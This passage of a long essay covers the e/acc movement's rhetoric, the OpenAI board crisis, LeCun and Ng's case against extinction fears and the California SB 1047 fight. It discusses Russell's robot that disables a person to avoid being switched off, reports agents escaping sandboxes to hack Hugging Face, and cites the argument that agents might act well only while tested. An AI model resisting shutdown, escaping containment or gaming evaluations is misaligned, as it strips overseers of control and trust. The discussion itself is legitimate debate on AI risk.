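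Suppose half of an industry is made up of firms that grow 20% a year and the other half of firms that don't grow. The industry grows 10% in the first year. By the second year the fast firms are a larger part of it, so growth rises to about 10.9%. If the two groups grow at 15% and 5% instead, the industry also starts at 10%, but growth rises only to about 10.2%. A rule that makes all firms behave alike therefore slows the rise in the industry's growth rate.

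This works as long as some members of the population can fail while the rest survive. Verdon's example was the COVID pandemic, when each American state chose its policies and could learn from the others. A bad policy mainly hurt the state that chose it. AI risk advocates fear failures that would spread far beyond the company responsible, and if one killed everybody, no one would be left to learn from it. Verdon acknowledged that more variance brings more downside but thought the upside was worth it. His argument is good for most technologies. Whether it holds for AI depends on how bad the worst failure could be, which is what the two sides disagree about.

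The *Notes* also say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that its founders would accept intelligence moving from bodies to machines. They expect conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones. Some critics concluded that Verdon would not mind if AI killed everyone. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong forum post, a commenter called this a smear, because Verdon has said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether markets make AI safe by themselves. This defence shows that Verdon does not want a catastrophe, but not that markets would prevent one.

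### Labels, badges and jokes

Bayeslord explained the movement's rapid spread by saying that its founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals of their opponents, so they posted short statements of principle and let sympathetic readers work out the rest. It turned out, he said, that "minimizing legibility helped minimize the attack surface area", meaning that critics had little to refute. This was true of the launch post of May 2022. Several people replied by asking what e/acc was, and anyone who wrote a careful response to a parody risked looking humourless.

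During 2023, supporters began adding "e/acc" to their names and profiles on the site. They included Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. The label contains no argument, but young founders could see from it what some of their potential investors believed.

Verdon argued that "decels", people who want to slow technology down, really want to control it, because slow change is easier to control. That is true of some governments. But the label covers someone who wants a six-month pause in training the largest models as well as someone who wants the economy to shrink. It makes sense only if there are just two choices, which is how Verdon presented the matter when he wrote that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". A writer at Techdirt objected to this either-or choice.

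Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, took another approach in the March 2023 conversation. He asked whether anyone could name a rationalist who had made something useful. (Rationalists are an online community devoted to clear reasoning, many of whom worry about AI.) Bayeslord jokingly offered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A seismologist who has never built a house can still tell you that it stands on a fault line, although people who have built things do know something about how they fail. Masad also simply insulted rationalists, suggesting that they lack discipline in their own lives and so "want a daddy in control" of the world.

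Opponents of AI risk advocacy repeatedly compared it to religious end-times belief. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen called AI risk advocates a millenarian cult. Bayeslord called them "apocalyptoids" in a post complaining that people wrongly thought e/acc opposed work on alignment. He wrote that such work was valuable and that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Bristow and colleagues found that scholars concerned with AI's present harms had also dismissed fears of extinction as "pseudo-religious" and a "fetish".

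Andreessen had accused the advocates of believing in an apocalypse, and Peter Thiel, another prominent venture capitalist, has associated them with the Antichrist. The Washington Post reported that in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

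The religious comparison reflects a serious worry, which Andreessen raised in March 2023 when he asked what could make the dispute violent. He reminded the others that Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had sent bombs to people who worked in technology, and said he had not opened physical mail since. He argued that someone who truly believed the world was ending would do anything. Bayeslord disavowed violence in e/acc's name. Advocates have good reason to describe the danger carefully, but a warning can be true even if it might provoke a violent person.

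### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no details, and people on X offered their own explanations.

On Saturday, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance on a "ridiculous stunt" and that everyone was now ready to throw them out of "polite sane person company". Beff Jezos replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised founders to choose board members friendly to e/acc. David Sacks called for Altman's return, a new board of founders and investors with "skin in the game", and the conversion of the non-profit into an ordinary company.

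These posts appear in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023), which Fortune published that Sunday. Lichtenberg acknowledged that no outsider knew exactly why the board had acted, but he explained the crisis as a conflict between accelerationists and doomers that had been built into OpenAI's structure from the start.

The explanation was plausible because OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. But Altman was an odd hero for accelerationists, since six months earlier he had signed the statement on extinction and asked the Senate to license powerful models.

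Evidence against the explanation came on Monday 20 November, when Emmett Shear, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, posted that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear said he had checked this before taking the job. Altman returned within two days, after nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave.

Later accounts of Altman's removal mostly concern trust. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the removal to a breakdown in relations between Altman and the board and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. Toner said on a podcast that May that Altman had misled the directors for years and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had voted to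 remove Altman, testified about a 52-page memo he had written for other directors, in which he accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying".

Safety did play some part. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and a board with a duty to humanity must be able to trust what its chief executive says about them. But this does not amount to a doomer plot to stop AI. Parlmer, Jezos and Sacks had reached their conclusions before any of this evidence was public.

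The crisis still made e/acc famous. Molly White writes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the phrase entered the mainstream when Altman was removed and then returned. In December Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned against the movement's attitude in a speech, saying that "you can't break things" when it comes to AI.

### Virtue signalling

Investors have also accused AI risk advocates of virtue signalling. In the March 2023 conversation, bayeslord said that effective altruists acted out of guilt for existing. Andreessen compared this to what Friedrich Nietzsche called slave morality, in which people treat self-denial as good and strength as wicked, and said that adopting it "massively signals virtue". He had already complained that people who fight progress now "get the moral credit". He was criticizing a culture more than any forecast about AI. That June he came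 closer to addressing the forecasts when he suggested that scientists who warn about their own inventions are claiming credit by confessing guilt.

In October 2025 Sacks, by then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were less virtuous than they seemed, suggesting that these advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The advocates told Zeff that the allegations were an attempt to intimidate critics.

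Philosophers disagree about whether virtue signalling is wrong. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke prefer the term "moral grandstanding", which they defined in a 2016 paper of that name. A person grandstands when they contribute to a moral discussion largely to make others think well of their morals. Tosi and Warmke think this is harmful because speakers make more extreme claims to outdo one another, express outrage so often that it stops meaning anything, and make listeners cynical about moral talk in general.

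This could happen among people who worry about AI. In a group that admires anyone who faces the danger squarely, a member might gain respect by giving a higher probability of doom. It could happen just as easily among accelerationists, where calling a delay "a form of murder" sounds braver than calling it a mistake. Tosi and Warmke argue that a grandstander may sincerely believe every word, so Andreessen's admission that many advocates "really mean it" does not rule out grandstanding. But Tosi and Warmke also advise against accusing particular people of it, because outsiders can rarely know someone's motives.

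Neil Levy defends virtue signalling in a 2021 paper, *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous*. He argues that a main purpose of moral talk is to show others which norms we are committed to, so that they know whether they can cooperate with us. These signals are also evidence, since if many thoughtful people confidently condemn something, we have reason to suspect it is wrong. Levy's argument is weaker when people copy one another, because a thousand people repeating an admired colleague's opinion add little evidence to that colleague's own.

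Suppose the charge of virtue signalling is true. A reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, hears that many scientists are worried, and raises it to 10%. The reader then learns that those scientists would have given the same warning whether or not they saw a danger, because it made them look good. Their warnings therefore aren't evidence either way, and the reader should go back to 5%, but no lower. Like any attack on motive, the charge doesn't affect arguments that the reader can check.

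There is also evidence that the charge is often false. In the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and answering a survey earns little public admiration. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he did not sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he believed that not signing would cost him most of his family's wealth. People don't usually give up that much money to look good, which suggests he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

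### Ridicule in the other direction

Critics mocked e/acc from the beginning. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", called its founders "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their "fanaticism + god complex". White describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across. Torres places e/acc and effective altruism an inch apart, because both look forward to a vast technological future, and puts research on AI's present harms three feet away.

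The most widely mocked post was probably one of Andreessen's. On 7 November 2025 Pope Leo XIV posted an appeal to "builders of #AI" to "cultivate moral discernment" in their work. Andreessen reposted it with a picture of a magazine journalist looking sceptically at the actress Sydney Sweeney during an interview about a controversial jeans advertisement. The picture suggested that the Pope was being tiresome, but Andreessen gave no reason, and Gizmodo had to infer what he meant in *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash*. The Pope had not proposed a pause or a law, so Andreessen could hardly have been objecting to a policy.

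The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, responded with a press release in which its director called Silicon Valley's leaders "self-styled God-Kings" and "clowns". She accused them of funding "pedo-bots" and cheating apps. The release is as abusive as anything from e/acc, and it doesn't explain what moral discernment would require of an AI company.

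Other critics accused Andreessen of "vice signaling", or acting cruelly to impress people who admire cruelty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pope Offers Wisdom* that such systematic mockery could not come from legitimate concern for the general welfare. This is the reverse of the charge of virtue signalling, but it has the same weakness, because a cruel joke is evidence about the person who makes it and not about his argument. Andreessen could be unkind to the Pope and still be right that slowing AI would cause deaths.

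Some people sympathetic to the industry worried that alienating the public would lead to regulation. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out" and causing them to "agitate for government regulation". After Andreessen's post about the Pope, which he later deleted, a technologist who writes as Near predicted that a new administration might regulate technology "to a halt" after 2028 because Americans had come to hate the industry.

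Verdon now runs Extropic. Deep Tech Week, an industry event, still bills him as Beff Jezos. In November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* alongside leaders of the movement he had set out to troll.

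## Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the scientific case for dismissing extinction fears

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who helped to build AI, have dismissed the fear of extinction as bluntly as the investor Marc Andreessen has. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. Ng co-founded Google Brain, the team that brought deep learning into Google's products, and has taught machine learning to millions of people online.

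Ng made the best-known joke in March 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He told a conference that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023, LeCun called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He used the word "preposterous" again in a January 2024 interview with TIME. That October he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea was "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported.

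These words would persuade only people who already agreed. But both men also have arguments, and LeCun's are specific enough that some can now be checked against progress in AI.

### What language models can't do

LeCun thinks that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will never become the machines people fear. In the TIME interview, which OODA Loop quoted, he said that no AI system could understand the physical world, plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal, or reason at length. He added that LLMs have no working memory. A system without these abilities could hardly take over. In May 2024 he wrote on X that people should have a hint of a design for AI smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than humans.

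In 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that an answer never recovers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that LLMs needed a different design, because no amount of extra training would remove the problem.

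Ng's joke about Mars made a separate point about timing. He accepted that killer robots might exist in the far future, but thought nobody could do useful work on a problem that distant. In December 2023 he described giving GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, asking it to reduce carbon emissions, and telling it that people were the main cause. He could not get it to use the command. This is some evidence that safety training works, but he tested only one model, with his own prompts.

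Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, responded to Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars by saying that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people, whereas nobody in 2015 was trying to overpopulate Mars.

Geoffrey Hinton disagrees with LeCun about the models themselves, because he thinks a system has to understand a text to predict its next word very well. In 2023 he decided that machines might overtake people much sooner than he had expected. Yoshua Bengio relies less on forecasts. He argued in a 2024 essay that nobody can rule out human-level AI arriving soon, and that safety research and laws take years, so the work has to start before anyone is certain.

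Several of LeCun's premises have since failed. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. His formula assumes that a model can't recover from an error, but developers now train models to check and revise their own reasoning. AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, using long arguments that a computer can check line by line.

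LeCun has conceded part of this. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24. Software is a large exception, because an AI system would need that skill to attack computers. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. To do so, they had to carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal.

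LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. Robots are still much less dependable than the models that write software. He may also be right that human-level AI needs a new design. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But this is reassuring only until somebody finds the new design, and LeCun has founded a company to look for it.

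### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with ambition. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and some social animals a drive to dominate, but AI never had to evolve. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Andreessen made a similar argument four years later, but LeCun supports his with examples. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and they don't try to rule one another. He said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that the most intelligent people are mostly not the ones who want to lead.

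Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for the magazine, pointed out that the people who do want to dominate are the ones who end up in power. He has a point, because if developers build thousands of AI systems, it is little comfort that most have no ambitions. LeCun replied that AI will be "subservient to us" because people will set its goals.

Russell's objection applies even to a machine with a modest goal. He made it in a 2019 Facebook discussion of the essay, during which Bengio pressed LeCun to answer. His example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. There is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and it can press a button that disables that person. Pressing the button raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%, so the robot will press it, without any hatred or fear of death. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that the same intermediate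 steps, such as staying switched on, are useful for very different goals. Hinton makes the same argument about power, saying that an AI that can choose its own subgoals will find that more control helps with almost anything.

LeCun answered that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that designers could add more safeguards when they saw bad behaviour. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for delivering the coffee and loses 10 for harming a person. Pressing the button now scores −9, and leaving it alone scores 0.99 on average, so the robot doesn't press it. This safeguard works if the designer anticipated the harm and the robot has the goals the designer intended. Hinton and Bengio doubt that developers can count on either.

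LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack shows how close the two positions can be. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments OpenAI built to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right about the sandboxes. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also blamed the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity. But if the agents got out while doing their assigned task, they behaved much like Russell's robot.

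### Can engineers make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe?

LeCun compares AI with aviation. In 2024 he wrote that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make a transatlantic passenger jet safe, because the turbojet did not exist yet. Engineers made jets safe over decades by building them and fixing what went wrong. In Seoul he said that with proper standards AI would be safer to develop than a jet. He also said that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people.

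LeCun proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system would predict the result of each possible action and choose the one that best met a goal set by a person. Built-in guardrails would forbid some actions even if they served the goal. An LLM, by contrast, learns good behaviour only through training, which a clever prompt can sometimes get around.

In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, since a baby is a rare example of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years. So they agree to some extent on what a safe machine would be like, but disagree about how likely companies are to build it before a dangerous one.

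The comparison with aircraft has two weaknesses. First, an air crash kills hundreds of people at most, and investigators can learn from the wreckage, whereas AI risk advocates fear a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it. Second, an aircraft cannot recognise a test. Michael Cohen, Bengio and others argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that a capable enough AI agent might recognise one and behave well until it was over.

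Aviation is also heavily regulated, and an airliner must be certified before it carries passengers. LeCun would answer that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He and Ng both relied on that distinction when they opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

LeCun worries more about who controls AI than about extinction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power in proprietary AI systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". He wants developers to publish their models so that no company or government controls what everyone reads. That is a serious reason to oppose some safety rules, even if he is wrong about extinction.

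### What other AI researchers think

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the chance of extinction as below 0.01%, Hinton's as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%. In the earlier example, a one-year pause causes 2 million deaths through delay, so it saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. LeCun's estimate of the entire risk is smaller than that, so by his estimate the pause would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. By Bengio's estimate, it would only have to remove about one eight-hundredth of the risk.

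The typical AI researcher's estimate falls between LeCun's and Bengio's. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 1,321 who answered a question on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was pulled up by some very large estimates. Across differently worded questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. More than half gave that answer in the 2024 survey that Alexander uses to defend the advocates.

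In the 2023 survey, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, although 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much selection can matter. People who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked a similar question before it began.

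The answers also depend on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When a nearly identical question asked about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Respondents whose answers shift by 69 years with the wording probably don't have firm views about extinction either. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought too many of the questions assumed the advocates' point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate them partly because they misunderstand the method.

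A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and came to a different conclusion. Karanam summarised it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as "Our survey suggests not". Both results can be right, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry more about misinformation. Opinion may also be changing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

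The surveys show that fear of extinction is common among people who understand the technology. They don't establish whether AI will kill everyone, since publishing a good paper on image recognition doesn't make anyone a good forecaster. Hinton complained in 2023 that LeCun, by calling the risk minuscule, gave great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts.

### Why experts disagree

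Sceptics may dismiss extinction fears because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. Neither possibility explains LeCun's view, since he was debating instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

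In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down interviews from Fridman's podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them, and had two people check a sample. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts.

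One of their examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI could do at the time. LeCun expects slow progress and effective countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require software that stays bug-free for a century or more, and that one failure could be final. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

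Speakers often leave premises out, so the language models had to supply some of them. Podcast guests also aren't typical of researchers. Still, the result is mildly encouraging, because new evidence can change a forecast more easily than it can change someone's values. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software suggests that evidence has changed his view of what AI can do, though it hasn't changed his conclusion.

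### LeCun after Meta

LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company he founded to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in physical surroundings. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he considers LLMs a dead end. In June he warned that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they charged more, while he was raising $1 billion for his own alternative, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). He gains if investors lose faith in LLMs, which is a reason to check his claims about them. But long before he started the company, he was saying that AI would have no wish to dominate.

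He has also become harsher about the people who disagree with him. In the October interview with Forlini, he called Dario Amodei of Anthropic "completely deluded" and effective altruism "super toxic", and said its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that LeCun had already called executives' warnings of mass job losses "extremely destructive" because he thought they were making high school students depressed.

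LeCun also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Ng, who runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, had said in October 2023 that large technology companies were spreading the fear of extinction to win regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that resigning from an AI company in protest lets young people "feel virtuous" while they keep their stock options.

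Andreessen and David Sacks back Donald Trump, but LeCun often criticizes him. In March 2025, as the administration cut science budgets, LeCun wrote that the United States "seems set on destroying its public research funding system" and suggested that Europe recruit the scientists who wanted to leave. Yet he agrees with Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the Hugging Face attack, which Bessent called the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

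## The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have written some of the advocates' requests into law. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and over the summer much of the technology industry tried to stop it. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Fortune (2024), comparing the two camps to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

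### What the bill required

Legislators had amended the bill eight times by early July and made large changes again in August, so a claim about the bill that was accurate in June could be wrong by September.

The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The term also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

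SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how the company would test for and prevent "critical harm". The developer would have had to publish the plan, but could have blacked out trade secrets and dangerous details. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

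The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million model, that meant $10 million and then $30 million. Fines applied only when a violation hurt someone, involved property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also protected employees from retaliation if they warned the state about a dangerous model, even if their company had broken no law.

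Wiener loosened the bill's requirements in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Wiener removed the threat of perjury charges, a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, and fines for violations that had caused no harm. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the change to the fines significantly weakened the bill's protection.

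### The opponents

a16z set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator organised a letter that more than 130 start-up founders signed. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's president, offered a shorter comment, which Fortune quoted: "EA just doing EA things".

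OpenAI joined the bill's opponents on 21 August. In a letter signed by Jason Kwon, the company predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and it argued for federal rules instead. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

In 2023 Andreessen predicted that large AI companies would use safety rules to shut out start-ups. But Meta, Google and OpenAI fought SB 1047 alongside start-up investors. This makes the bill a poor example of regulatory capture, though it doesn't refute his theory, because OpenAI might still have hoped for federal rules that suited it.

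Both sides had financial interests in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, some of them open-source. The news site Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which supported the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and might have gained business from compulsory audits. Hendrycks then gave up his stake.

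### Would developers have gone to prison?

Y Combinator's letter made the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported it on 24 June. At the time, the bill required a senior company officer to certify the company's compliance every year, under penalty of perjury.

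Y Combinator's claim was false, because perjury in California requires stating something one knows to be false, and an officer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have lied. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim a "scare tactic" and wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". In its podcast notes, *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, a16z was more accurate when it warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could mean jail. The warning would have been correct if it had specified that the misrepresentation had to be knowing.

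a16z also had a good objection to the way the clause worked. The officer had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody had yet seen. Lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, and the certificates would become useless. Anthropic, too, wanted the word "perjury" out of the bill. After Wiener removed it in August, the bill created no new crime.

### Would it have covered start-ups?

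Wiener told a16z and Y Combinator that start-ups "aren't covered by the bill", because it applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. a16z replied on 2 August that the bill also applied to fine-tuning, "regardless of training costs".

a16z was right on this narrow point, although Brookings lists its statement among the misrepresentations. The bill before the California Legislature in July set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, far more than most start-ups could spend on adapting somebody else's model. But computing gets cheaper, and the same fine-tuning might one day have cost $3 million. The $10 million minimum that Wiener added in August closed this gap.

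a16z then overstated its case. It wrote that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would come under the law. The bill placed its safety duties on "developers", and a person who made small changes to a model was not one. a16z also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. But these companies had not made their models by fine-tuning a covered one. They had trained them from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, and none had reached it.

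The claim was false for ordinary start-ups, but a few start-ups did have reason to worry. Several of a16z's companies had raised well over $100 million, and any that spent more than $100 million on training a single model would have had the same duties as Google. The whistleblower rules also applied to the big developers' contractors, and Anthropic complained that these could include food vendors.

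Y Combinator argued that companies would leave because the bill exempted developers outside California. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. a16z objected that the text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. A judge would have had to decide whether the bill covered out-of-state developers.

### Would it have ended open-source AI?

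A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't switch off the copies. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that the bill's shutdown requirement therefore seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument.

The July text of SB 1047 was ambiguous about whether developers had to be able to shut down models they didn't control. Wiener insisted that the duty had only ever applied to models in the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The text limited the duty to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but a separate line required the ability to shut down "a covered model", with no such limit, and a16z read that line literally. A court might have sided with Wiener, since a downloaded model is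 an unmodified copy. The final text added the limit to that line, and after that the critics' argument about the shutdown requirement was wrong.

A better objection concerned liability for what other people do with a released model. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, raised it in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She wrote that if original developers were liable for later misuse, they would naturally stop releasing open models, and smaller companies that build on those models would lose access to them.

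Safeguards on AI models are easy to remove. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip them from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which strongly supports the bill, acknowledges the problem. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI has said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that training data. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible for the model until someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as its training had taken. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning.

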